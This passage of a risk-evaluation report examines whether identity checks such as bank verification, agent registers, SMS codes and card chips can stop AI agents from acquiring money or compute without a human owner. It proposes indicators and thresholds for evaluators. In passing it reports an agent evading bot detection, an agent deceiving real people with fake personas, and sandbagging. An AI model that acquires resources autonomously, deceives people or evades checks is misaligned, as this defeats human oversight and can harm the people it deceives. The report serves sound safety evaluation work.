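Limits also inconvenience honest customers. Requiring confirmation defeats the purpose of an agent meant to act while its owner sleeps, and low caps are a nuisance for a small business that suddenly needs more servers. A service can reduce the inconvenience by applying strict limits only to large or unusual actions, but those limits would then rarely affect an agent with modest needs.

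### An agent credential as a new way in

A recognised credential could also let agents into services that now keep them out. Fraud filters block many legitimate agents along with malicious ones because both behave like software. Brodsky wants payment companies to build KYA checks into their fraud systems to reduce these false refusals, and expects agents to need prior human approval for payments until that happens. If he is right, successful KYA systems will remove one of the steps that still require a human.

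Security could also suffer if the new credential is weaker than the one it supplements. Cybernetica, which helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism of the agent code and recommended that ministries reject the draft as written. According to Daily Baltic, Cybernetica's development manager, Arne Ansper, said that an agent would need authentication and signing about as strong as an ID card's. He warned that agents with weaker security and broad authority could make the whole system less secure.

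Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance each year of taking over an account through the owner's ID card and a 1% chance through the agent's credential. If either one gives full access, the attacker's chance of getting in is about 1.1%, or 11 times the chance with the ID card alone. If the agent's credential allows only $200 of spending a month, the attacker is just as likely to get in but can take much less through that credential.

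A standing credential would weaken the identity barrier most at account opening. If banks accepted the credential as proof of identity, an agent could open any number of accounts after a single approval, much as it could with standing permission to use its owner's digital identity wallet.

The full title of Warner's draft refers to "nondiscriminatory transfer", which suggests that registered agents might gain some right of access to services. That would be a risk for a bank or shop that had to admit every registered agent, because it would depend heavily on the quality of the register.

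### When registration strengthens the barrier

A register helps only if the services that supply money and computing power consult it. Card networks are well placed to require registration, as Mastercard already does. Cloud providers are not part of the September collaboration, and no law requires them to consult a register.

The register must also check the people behind its entries at least as carefully as a bank would. If an email address were enough, an agent could register itself under an invented name and get a credential that looked more trustworthy than an anonymous browser session. Entries should expire every few months unless their owners renew them in person or with a signed credential, so that abandoned agents don't stay registered.

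An agent's ability to open new accounts with a credential matters more than its ability to spend from existing ones. If a bank accepts the credential for payments within a limit but still asks a human to approve each new account, registration adds a check without removing one. The agent would need its owner's help less often than it does now if the bank treated the credential as proof of identity.

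Expulsion has to take effect quickly across firms, which will be difficult while each network keeps its expulsion decisions separate. A register of agents, like a register of company owners, should also let authorities see how much depends on one person. Privacy advocates will object to that, as they do to tracking in digital identity wallets.

An agent that could earn and spend enough in stablecoins would have no reason to join even a register that met all these conditions.

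## How earlier identity checks wore out or held

Digital identity wallets and agent registers are too new for anyone to know how long they will work, but older checks have a track record. This section compares five: security questions drawn from personal records, codes sent by text message, chips in payment cards, puzzles meant to tell people from software, and signed chips in passports. Only some establish a legal identity, and their designers were worried about human criminals, not AI agents. But all five require something that an impostor is supposed to lack, and criminals have had years to look for ways around them.

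### Security questions

In January 2014 the IRS began letting American taxpayers download their tax records through a service called Get Transcript. Users had to confirm an email address, enter five pieces of personal information and answer questions whose answers only the taxpayer should have known. The questions were meant to stop someone who had already stolen the basic details.

The IRS's identity questions stopped fewer than one in five of the impostors who reached them in the first wave of attacks it identified, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The Internal Revenue Service Did Not Identify and Assist All Individuals* (2016). Impostors made 224,688 attempts, reached the questions in 151,943 of them and passed in 124,870, or 82% of those that reached the questions. The IRS noticed the attack only because an unusual number of its confirmation emails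 could not be delivered. It withdrew the service in May 2015, 16 months after launch. The Inspector General later found another 355,262 accounts that unauthorised users might have entered.

Federal agencies verified applicants' identities by asking questions whose answers came from commercial credit files, which criminals could steal. In 2017, the year of a large data breach at the credit agency Equifax, NIST issued guidance that effectively prohibited such questions for sensitive services. GAO's *Data Protection* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, found that four of the six federal agencies it reviewed still relied on them for at least some users. Officials said the alternatives, such as photographed identity cards and checks on mobile phones, were expensive and excluded some applicants. The health department did not produce a plan to phase the questions out of its Medicare and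 Medicaid services until October 2023. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) now forbid using them to verify identity but allow them as an additional fraud check.

So the questions had failed at the IRS at least eight years before the health department planned to stop using them. An evaluator who checked only whether agencies still asked them would have thought the check still worked.

### Codes sent by text message

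A code sent to a customer's phone blocks a thief who has only a password or a card number. The main weakness is that a thief can trick the customer into sharing the code. NIST began to withdraw support for these codes in a July 2016 draft, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Denounces SMS 2FA*. Ten years later, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* still permits codes sent over the phone network, but classifies them as "restricted" and requires services to offer an alternative.

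Some banking regulators have gone further. Malaysia ended the use of text codes for bank transactions in 2023, and Singapore followed, according to Commsrisk, a telecommunications news site. Banks in the United Arab Emirates had to stop sending codes by text or email by the end of March 2026 (Khaleej Times' *No more OTPs* (2026)). The Philippines told its banks to limit or stop using such codes by June, according to Gulf News' *Countries phasing out SMS OTPs for online banking security*. Banks usually replace the codes with approval in their own app on a registered phone.

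British figures suggest that the codes have lost only some of their effectiveness. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), criminals get around them by deceiving customers, but the codes and related measures have reduced the average loss per case. Between 2016 and 2025, fraudulent remote purchases rose from 1.44 million cases to 3.20 million, but the average loss fell from £300 to £132, so total losses hardly changed.

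If a check halves the gain from each victim, a fraudster has to find twice as many victims to make the same money. Software can find them more easily than a person can, so a check that mainly reduces the gain from each success would probably restrain an AI agent less than it restrains a person.

### Chips in payment cards

A magnetic stripe holds fixed data that a criminal can copy onto another card. A chip uses a secret key to respond to the payment terminal, which makes a working copy much harder to produce. British banks began issuing chip cards in October 2003. The table combines figures from Electronic Payments International, PYMNTS and UK Finance.

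| UK losses | 2004 | 2008 | 2010 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £129.7m | £169.8m | £47.6m | £36.9m | £4.7m |
| Remote purchases | £150.8m | £328.4m | £226.9m | £432.3m | £423.5m |

Counterfeit fraud in British shops soon fell by more than two-thirds from its 2004 level, according to American Banker's *No Easy Fixes For United Kingdom's Growing Card-Not-Present Fraud*. But total counterfeit losses peaked in 2008 because criminals used copies of British cards in countries that still relied on the magnetic stripe. *EMV* (Anderson and Murdoch, 2014) notes that these losses took five years to return to their previous level. They kept falling as other countries adopted chips, and UK Finance puts the reduction over 20 years at 95%.

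Chips did almost nothing to protect purchases made online or by phone, where no terminal reads them. In the United States, fraud also shifted toward these remote purchases as chip use grew. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, found that the share of in-person card spending authenticated by chip rose from 3.2% to 26.4% between 2015 and 2016. In-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

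Online shopping was growing too, so these figures don't prove that chips drove the same criminals online. In Britain, remote fraud losses rose 243% between 2001 and 2008, while online spending rose 524%. But in the United States, remote fraud grew faster than remote spending, so more shopping cannot explain the whole increase there.

Chips in payment cards have blocked counterfeiting for two decades wherever terminals require them, but they have not reduced the total that criminals steal. British card fraud was £504.8 million in 2004 and £594.9 million in 2025, although it is now a smaller share of spending.

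### Puzzles and passport chips

Around 2000, websites began using CAPTCHAs, which usually asked visitors to type out distorted text. They blocked simple programs that registered accounts in bulk. In 2014 Google reported that its software could solve the hardest distorted text 99.8% of the time. Many sites have since moved to scoring a visitor's behaviour in the background, a form of bot detection like the one AISI's agent got past on GitHub.

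Passports with signed chips spread in the mid-2000s. The issuing state's signature covers the holder's details and portrait, so a forger who alters the printed page can't make the chip match. In about 20 years, criminals do not appear to have forged the signature of a state that protected its key properly. But some checkers don't verify the signature. In 2018 two US senators complained that American border officers still lacked the software to do so, more than a decade after the United States began requiring such passports from many visitors. Impostors can also borrow a genuine passport or trick the issuing office into giving them one.

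Passport chips remain in use, and other checks are moving towards the same design. NIST's highest class of identity evidence now requires the issuer to sign the data and to have confirmed in a supervised enrolment that the holder physically exists.

### What separates the checks that lasted

The clearest difference between the checks that wore out and those that held is whether an impostor can copy or produce the required proof. Anyone who knows the answer to a security question can use it, as can anyone who learns a texted code before it expires. A secret key stored in a chip is designed never to leave the chip. Checking a face over video is closer to a security question, because photographs of the face are often public and software can generate more.

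Impostors can repeat an attempt many times if each one takes little money or effort. The IRS attackers made hundreds of thousands of attempts. Misusing a genuine payment card usually requires stealing it first, which limits the scale of the crime but doesn't stop it. The technology that nearly eliminated counterfeit cards barely changed British losses on lost and stolen cards, which were £114.4 million in 2004 and £109.8 million in 2025. The use of lent and stolen identities may be just as persistent once identities become difficult to forge.

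Whoever bears the loss from a failed identity check has a reason to fix it. European banks charged shops for disputed purchases made without a PIN, so shops installed PIN terminals. When the PIN had been used, banks often blamed the cardholder, which gave the banks less reason to look for flaws. The IRS chose a weak check for Get Transcript because it had rated the risk as low. If an AI agent uses an account under a false name to receive honest earnings and pay a server bill, the bank loses nothing, so its main reason to improve its check is the threat of a regulator's penalty.

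Revoking a credential helps only if it happens before an impostor has finished using it. A text code expires within minutes, but a thief can use it sooner. No one can cancel a person's date of birth or past addresses after a leak. A bank can freeze an account at any time, which should restrain an agent that needs the account long term more than a thief who needs it only briefly.

On the first two measures, a photographed document and a selfie resemble the checks that wore out, while a signed credential in a digital identity wallet resembles a payment chip. Britain's experience suggests that wallets could take years to reduce fraud if banks keep accepting the older evidence.

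### A simple hazard estimate

A hazard is the rate at which things that still work stop working. If it stays constant at h per year, the chance that a check survives t years is:

S(t) = e^(−h × t)

Suppose, for illustration, that four of six comparable checks stopped blocking impostors within ten years. One-third survived, so the failure rate, assuming it is constant, is h = ln(3) / 10, or about 0.11 a year. At that rate, a check that works today has a e^(−0.33), or about 0.72, chance of lasting three more years.

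The answer depends heavily on the choice of cases. The next table covers the five checks described above and counts security questions, text codes and puzzles as having failed within ten years.

| Cases counted | Failed within ten years | Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting three more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six illustrative checks | 4 of 6 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| All five, with payment chips as a success | 3 of 5 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
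| All five, with payment chips as a failure because fraud moved online | 4 of 5 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Only questions, codes and puzzles | 3 of 3 | 0.16* | 0.62* |
| Only the two kinds of chip | 0 of 2 | 0.03* | 0.92* |

The starred rows include one imaginary failure and one imaginary survivor, which is a standard correction. Without it, three failures out of three would imply that no check of that kind could last, and two survivors out of two would imply that chips last forever.

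Even counting the failures requires judgement. Distorted text lasted about 14 years if Google's result marks its end, but many services still use it. If four of six checks had failed within 15 years instead of ten, the yearly hazard would be 0.07 and a check's chance of lasting three more years would be 0.80.

With only six cases, the margin of error is also wide. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, four failures out of six would give a 90% range of roughly 0.54 to 0.88 for the chance that a check lasts three years. The true uncertainty is larger because the cases weren't chosen at random. They are well known, and dramatic failures become well known more easily than checks that quietly work.

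Assuming a constant hazard is probably too optimistic for remote checks that rely on images, since the tools for faking images are improving quickly. At twice the historical hazard rate, the chance of a check lasting three years would fall from 0.72 to 0.52. The estimate also assumes that the check works now, and the DHS trials showed that some document checks on sale do not.

The chip row is the better guide to whether anyone will forge signed credentials. It doesn't cover the risk that an agent will get around them another way, as card fraudsters did.

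### Forecasts about identity checks and agents

On 1 February 2024 Gartner (2024), a research and advisory firm, predicted that by 2026 deepfake attacks on face biometrics would lead 30% of enterprises to stop considering such identity checks "reliable in isolation". Its analyst Akif Khan said that existing standards for liveness checks did not cover attacks that replace the camera's video feed. Gartner's research indicated that these attacks rose 200% in 2023, but its announcement did not include the number of attacks.

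The prediction is hard to score as written. "By 2026" could mean the beginning or the end of the year, and "enterprises" could mean all large companies or only those that use face checks. A fair test would need a representative survey asking companies whether they trusted a face check by itself and, if not, whether deepfakes were the reason. Counts of attacks or sales of detection software can't replace one. A company might buy extra controls because a regulator required them, or might never have relied on a face check alone.

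Rule-makers have at least moved in the direction Gartner expected, as NIST's new guidelines and the European Banking Authority's draft standards show. This supports Gartner's warning about the technology but not its figure of 30%. Even an accurate figure would measure companies' confidence, which can fall before a check fails or long afterward, as it did with the security questions.

Forecasts about agents with money are also hard to use. In May 2026, BlockEden.xyz suggested there might be a thousand agent-formed companies within a year, but company registers don't generally record whether software filled in the form. Visa's chief executive forecast in October that agentic commerce would remain "very small" for another year, but gave no numerical threshold. Both forecasts could come true without any agent opening an account that lacked a human owner.

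## Observations that should change how evaluators treat identity checks

Whenever a developer releases a model, someone has to judge whether it could acquire money or computing power on its own, and that judgement includes an assumption about identity checks. Evaluators should state this assumption and decide beforehand what would make them change it. Otherwise they may repeat the mistake of the American agencies that kept using security questions for years after thieves had learned the answers.

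### Blocker, cost or no obstacle

An evaluator who assumes that an identity check will stop the agent concludes that the model cannot get the resource, however well it does everything else. An evaluator can instead assume that the agent will get past the check by spending money and time, or ignore the check and ask only whether the agent could complete the other steps.

How evaluators should treat an identity check can depend on the agent's situation. A bank's identity check doesn't stop an agent that spends from its owner's account, but it might block an agent with no owner. Evaluators therefore have to specify the agent's starting position and the amount of resources involved before they decide how to treat the check.

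Calling an identity check a blocker requires the most evidence. The evaluator has to show that the agent would almost never pass, even with all its retries, and that it could not get the same resource from a less careful provider. AISI normally repeats each task ten times per model, which is too few to show that an agent would almost never pass. An agent that failed all ten attempts could still have a true pass rate of 26%, because an agent with that rate would fail all ten about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 independent failures in a row.

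A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no unprompted reasoning about underperforming, although a few models detected that they were being tested and acted differently.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful capability and that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Kinniment and colleagues did not think their 2023 tests gave good assurance about the next generation of models, and they expected further training of the existing ones to produce much more competent agents. The case that an identity check blocks agents should therefore rest mainly on how the check works, for example on whether it requires a signature that nobody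 can forge or an appearance in person. Agents' failed attempts to pass the check are only supporting evidence.

To treat the check as a cost, an evaluator needs an estimate of what an account costs the agent per month of use:

monthly cost = (a / p + d × r) / m

Here a is the price of one attempt, p the chance that it succeeds, d the number of days the agent waits, r its running cost per day and m the number of months a typical account lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt costs $5 and succeeds 2% of the time, the agent waits 14 days at $50 a day, and an account lasts five months. The agent spends $250 on attempts and $700 on waiting, a total of $950, or $190 for each month of use. That adds 13% to the cost of renting one processor, which is $1,460 a month at the price assumed earlier. If accounts lasted only one month, the check would add 65%. The agent must also have the $950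 at the start, but the agents in the Bottleneck Labs trials had $300.

An evaluator can justify a rating of "no obstacle" with one well-documented route that supplies enough of the resource and has either no identity check or one that agents nearly always pass. Small purchases made with cryptocurrency from sellers who don't ask for identification already qualify.

### What a realistic test would involve

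RepliBench's identity test was much easier than a bank's. The AI Security Institute calls the system that agents had to get past "simple". The institute also simulated the email and text-message steps in a separate task about opening an Amazon cloud account.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed the "limit eval", the hardest test of a capability that evaluators could in principle run within about a year. Evaluators can routinely use simpler tests, provided that a model that fails the simpler test would almost certainly fail the limit eval. If a model passes the limit eval, no practical test remains that could reassure evaluators, and Karnofsky argued that they should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability.

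A limit eval for identity would need a bank or payment company to agree to take part. The agent would start with a modest budget, no principal and no human help. To succeed, it would have to pass the provider's ordinary checks and still have a working account three months later. The provider would confine the agent to its own systems, tell its regulator beforehand, and fix any weakness before publication. The published result would include the pass rate but not the method.

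Consent makes such a test lawful, but the evaluators would also have to contain the agent. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned its tests, and could resume most of its evaluation work. An agent practising impersonation needs at least as much supervision as one practising hacking, since its mistakes could also affect real people.

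No evaluator appears to have published a test of this kind. It would be expensive, and a bank has little to gain from a public finding that software can fool it. A regulator could more easily arrange such a test, perhaps within a supervised trial like Hong Kong's.

### Indicators and proposed thresholds

The table lists observations that should change how evaluators treat identity checks. The thresholds are this reference's own proposals, and other evaluators may reasonably choose different numbers.

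| Observation | Where to look | Proposed threshold | Treatment it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion: an agent completes realistic identity proofing in an authorised test | Evaluators' and developers' safety reports | Two passes in 20 independent attempts at a consenting provider, without human help | Cost. No obstacle if over half the attempts pass and the accounts last three months |
| Erosion: accounts no longer require a verified human | Account terms, banking rules | One licensed bank or payment firm offers such accounts to the public and allows at least $1,500 a month | No obstacle, up to the account's limit |
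| Erosion: an agent controls money or computing power with no traceable principal | Incident reports, court records, analysis of cryptocurrency payments | One case that lasts 30 days and involves at least $1,500, where two independent investigations find no principal | Cost at that scale. No obstacle after three unrelated cases |
| Erosion: enforcement falls | Regulators' annual reports, new exemptions | Inspections and penalties both halve within two years, or a large economy exempts a class of accounts from identification | An early review. Cost if another sign of erosion appears |
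| Hardening: banks close the fallback channel | Account-opening terms, regulators' inspections | No licensed bank in the country accepts a photographed document and a selfie alone, for new or recovered accounts | Blocker for bank accounts there, if the agent has no principal |
| Hardening: signed credentials become mandatory | Laws in force, regulators' guidance | Every new account requires one, with fresh approval by the holder each time | Blocker for the accounts covered, if the agent has no principal |
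| Hardening: services enforce agent registration | Card-network rules, cloud providers' terms, authorised tests | The main card networks and largest cloud providers refuse unregistered agents, and fewer than one in 100 undeclared agents get through a test | Cost, where the check was no obstacle before |

The threshold of two passes in 20 separates strong checks from weak ones fairly well. An agent with a true pass rate of 1% would reach two passes about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 93% for an agent with a rate of 20%. An independent evaluator should run the test or at least verify it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for predicting AI progress, notes that outside testers often measure substantially lower scores than developers report.

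The $1,500 threshold is low, roughly the monthly cost of one rented processor. A case that barely met it would not show whether an AI agent could get contracts for thousands of processors. The 30-day minimum excludes accounts that a bank notices and closes almost at once. Two investigations are required because "no principal" might only mean that a journalist did not find one.

Falling enforcement is the most ambiguous sign. A regulator may impose fewer penalties because banks have improved, so the threshold also counts inspections. Exemptions are easier to interpret. FinCEN's 2025 decision to stop requiring American companies to report their owners would not meet the threshold, because banks must still identify those owners. A similar exemption for bank accounts would meet it.

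The thresholds for hardening apply to the weakest channel because an impostor can choose which channel to use. A survey showing that 90% of banks require signed credentials would therefore not justify calling identity checks a blocker, since an impostor could go to one of the other banks. Even a national rule without exceptions would not block an agent that could manage with a foreign account or a cryptocurrency wallet.

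As of early December 2026, no public evidence appears to meet any threshold in the table.

### Published tripwires and early-warning schemes

Companies and researchers have published thresholds for many dangerous capabilities, usually as if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the basic form, in which a developer or regulator names a tripwire capability and any model that has it needs additional safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and finds that most set capability thresholds and check test results against them.

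None of the six tripwires Karnofsky proposed directly covers identity checks or resource acquisition. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one concerns persuasion, and one concerns the ability to automate AI research. He chose the last one for autonomy, one of the four domains he considered, although he described that domain as ways for AI models to build up significant resources without humans.

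This may follow from his criteria, which say that a tripwire should guard against a risk that is costly to mitigate and could plausibly do tens of billions of dollars of damage. He argued that fraud may not qualify because early incidents might lead banks to spend more on detection before the damage became very large. That reasoning applies less well to an agent that rents a server and pays its bills, because it might not cause an incident that a bank would notice.

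Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, has the most detailed early-warning mechanism. For each critical capability, Google sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level, with a safety buffer between them, to warn if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response, which may include moving the threshold if the danger still looks distant. Google can also test more often when progress speeds up. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment, but it sets no level for acquiring resources.

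OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a research category. OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests for its research categories because they did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so it may reclassify this category. OpenAI (2026) also uses parts of the framework to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU, so a change could matter beyond the company's internal rules.

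Evaluators could handle identity checks in two stages, with one indicator starting a review and a second source of evidence changing how they treat the checks. OpenAI followed a similar process with its model Astra. After an early warning that Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, OpenAI ran more tests. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach that published threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

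Smaller developers can use METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template that includes "pre-hazard" thresholds and an early-warning protocol. All these schemes track what a model can do, but an identity check can also fail without any change in the model, because a bank relaxes its terms or a legislature changes the law. The table above therefore includes observations about institutions, which a developer's own tests would not cover.

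*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns against treating indicators as tripwires for automatic responses. AI systems have passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none dramatically changed policy by itself. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their meaning when a system crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances. These are good reasons not to use the table to decide whether a developer may release a model. Changing an assumption in a risk assessment is a much smaller step, and fixing the threshold beforehand makes it harder for an evaluator to explain away an unwelcome result.

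### False alarms

The most common false alarm is a headline saying an agent opened a bank account when a human was the verified customer, as at Meow and probably in the case of Manfred. An evaluator can usually sort these stories by asking whose identity the provider verified and whether that person agreed. If a willing owner passed the check, the owner was delegating to the agent and the check worked as intended.

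Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, described the July incident at AISI as showing a new and troubling readiness to deceive real people. That is a fair description, but none of the fake online personas in the incident had to pass a legal identity check.

Growth in financial tools for agents also may not mean that agents can open accounts themselves. AISI classified more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. AISI did not verify the publishers' claims about their tools, and even if those claims were accurate, most such tools presumably act on an account that someone has already opened.

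Vendors' counts of detected deepfakes, rising totals of agent payments and better scores on simplified benchmarks may justify a closer look, but each would be nearly as likely if identity checks were working perfectly.

Theft from an agent's owner is harder to classify. If an agent misuses an account its owner lent it, evaluators should record the case as evidence about delegated authority and not change their estimate for agents without a principal.

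### Updating on one observation

Bayes' rule shows how much a single indicator should change an evaluator's estimate. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that the blocker has failed. An indicator then appears that had a 50% chance of appearing if the blocker had failed and a 10% chance if it had not. The indicator can appear without a failure because reports are sometimes wrong and test results can be flukes.

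Out of 1,000 situations like this one, the blocker has failed in 50, and the indicator appears in 25 of those. The blocker still works in the other 950, and the indicator appears in 95 of those. The chance that it has failed, given that the indicator appeared, is therefore:

25 / (25 + 95) = 0.208, or about 21%

The indicator raises the chance of failure fourfold, but the blocker probably still works. If the evaluator looks carefully for the indicator and does not find it, the chance of failure falls to 25 / (25 + 855), or about 2.8%.

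The result depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. If the indicator had a 0.3 chance of appearing while the blocker worked, the updated chance would be only 8%. A headline about an agent with a bank account might have a 0.9 chance of appearing if the blocker had failed and 0.8 if it had not, so it would raise the estimate only from 5% to 5.6%. Evaluators would gain little by recording it.

A second indicator as informative as the one in the main example would raise the chance from 21% to 57%, if it were independent of the first. Two newspaper reports of the same incident count as one indicator, and so do two successful tests of the same model against the same company's software if the model exploited the same flaw both times.

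### When to stop relying on the check

An evaluator does not have to believe that the blocker has probably failed before dropping it, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let p be the chance that it has failed and c the cost of wrongly discounting a check that still works. Suppose that wrongly relying on a failed check costs k times as much. The expected costs are:

relying: p × k × c

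discounting: (1 − p) × c

The evaluator should stop relying on the check when the first is larger than the second, which happens when:

p > 1 / (1 + k)

If wrongly relying on the check is ten times as harmful as wrongly dropping it, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The evaluator should therefore keep relying on the check at the original 5% and stop at 21%. The next table shows how the answer changes with this ratio.

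| Cost of wrongly relying, relative to wrongly discounting | Stop relying above | At 5% | At 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | Rely | Rely |
| 3 times | 25% | Rely | Rely |
| 10 times | 9% | Rely | Stop |
| 30 times | 3% | Stop | Stop |

The ratio of ten is an assumption, and the right figure depends on how the developer releases the model. Relying on a failed check does less damage if the developer can still withdraw the model than if it has published the weights. AISI notes that once weights are published, users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and disable its other safeguards, and the developer cannot patch it. An evaluator might therefore use a ratio of three for a hosted model and 30 for one with published weights. If the check had a 5% chance of failing, the evaluator could then rely on it for the hosted model but not for the one with published weights.

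The rule determines only whether the check still blocks agents. If the check no longer blocks them, evaluators should normally treat it as an obstacle that agents can overcome with extra effort or expense. Evaluators need separate evidence, like that in the table of indicators, to conclude that it is no obstacle.

### Does dropping the blocker early overstate the risk?

If wrongly relying on a blocker is ten times as bad as wrongly dropping it, an evaluator would drop it while it still had about a 90% chance of working. Critics can fairly object that most such decisions would be wrong. A developer might delay a useful model or use up safety staff's time on an agent that any bank would have stopped. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly argues that people underestimate the harms of excessive caution in general because they are spread out and slow to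 appear, and that an appeal to catastrophic outcomes can justify almost any amount of spending if nobody limits it.

The objection is a good reason to estimate the ratio honestly. If an evaluator can't explain why relying on a failed check would be ten times as bad as discounting a working one, the 9% threshold has no basis. Karnofsky's point about banks also supports a lower ratio for some models, because institutions that respond quickly to early incidents limit the damage.

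But dropping the blocker often changes the final estimate less than critics fear, because the agent can still fail at other steps. In the earlier example with a 5% chance of earning enough, removing the identity check raised the overall chance of success only from 0.8% to 4%. Treating the check as a cost would raise it by less. An evaluator can publish estimates with and without the blocker, so readers can see how much the low estimate depends on the bank's identity check. If both estimates lead to the same decision about release, the evaluator doesn't need to settle whether the check should count as a blocker.

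If countries close their fallback channels, evaluators can correct the overstatement by again counting identity checks as a blocker for the accounts concerned. By contrast, a developer cannot take back model weights it has published.

### Do the indicators arrive too late?

An impostor who passes an identity check looks like an ordinary customer, so the clearest evidence that the check failed may never become public. The IRS noticed the attack on its tax records only because its emails bounced. An agent that paid its bills for a year under a false name would leave even fewer traces, and there might be hundreds of such cases by the time an investigator documented one.

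This objection is largely right about the third row of the table, which depends on someone discovering an agent with no principal. Such a discovery is convincing, but its absence proves little. Suppose the chance of a public report is 0.1 if the blocker has failed and 0.02, through error, if it has not. One report would raise a 5% chance of failure to 21%, as in the earlier example. The absence of a report would lower it only to 4.6%. Evaluators should not cite a lack of known cases as evidence that checks work.

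Evaluators can also use indicators that don't depend on catching anyone. Banks publish their account terms, legislatures publish their laws, and an authorised test can reveal a weakness before an agent exploits it outside the test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends basing security measures mainly on demonstrated capabilities, without waiting for widespread use, while accounting for real-world barriers.

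Testing the most advanced models would also give some warning about openly available ones. AISI reported in December 2025 that openly available models lagged four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. If a closed model passed the authorised test, evaluators might have about that long before anyone could run an equally capable model without supervision. That is enough time for a bank to replace its software, but passing a law takes much longer.

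Banks could find some undetected failures of identity checks by choosing existing accounts at random and rechecking their holders' identities, preferably in person. If one account in 1,000 had a false holder, a sample of 1,000 would have a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance. The recheck would miss people who had willingly lent their identities, and the bank could not always tell whether a person or an agent had been using a false account. It would still give evaluators a measured rate of false accounts that monitoring had missed, which neither vendors' counts nor court cases provide.

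Evaluators can also set an expiry date on their assumption that an identity check works. At the rough historical failure rate of 0.11 a year, the probability that a check has failed would rise from zero today to above the 1/11 threshold after about ten months, even without new observations. If that probability were already 5% today, it would pass the threshold after about five months. An evaluator who could not renew the evidence by then would stop treating the check as a blocker.
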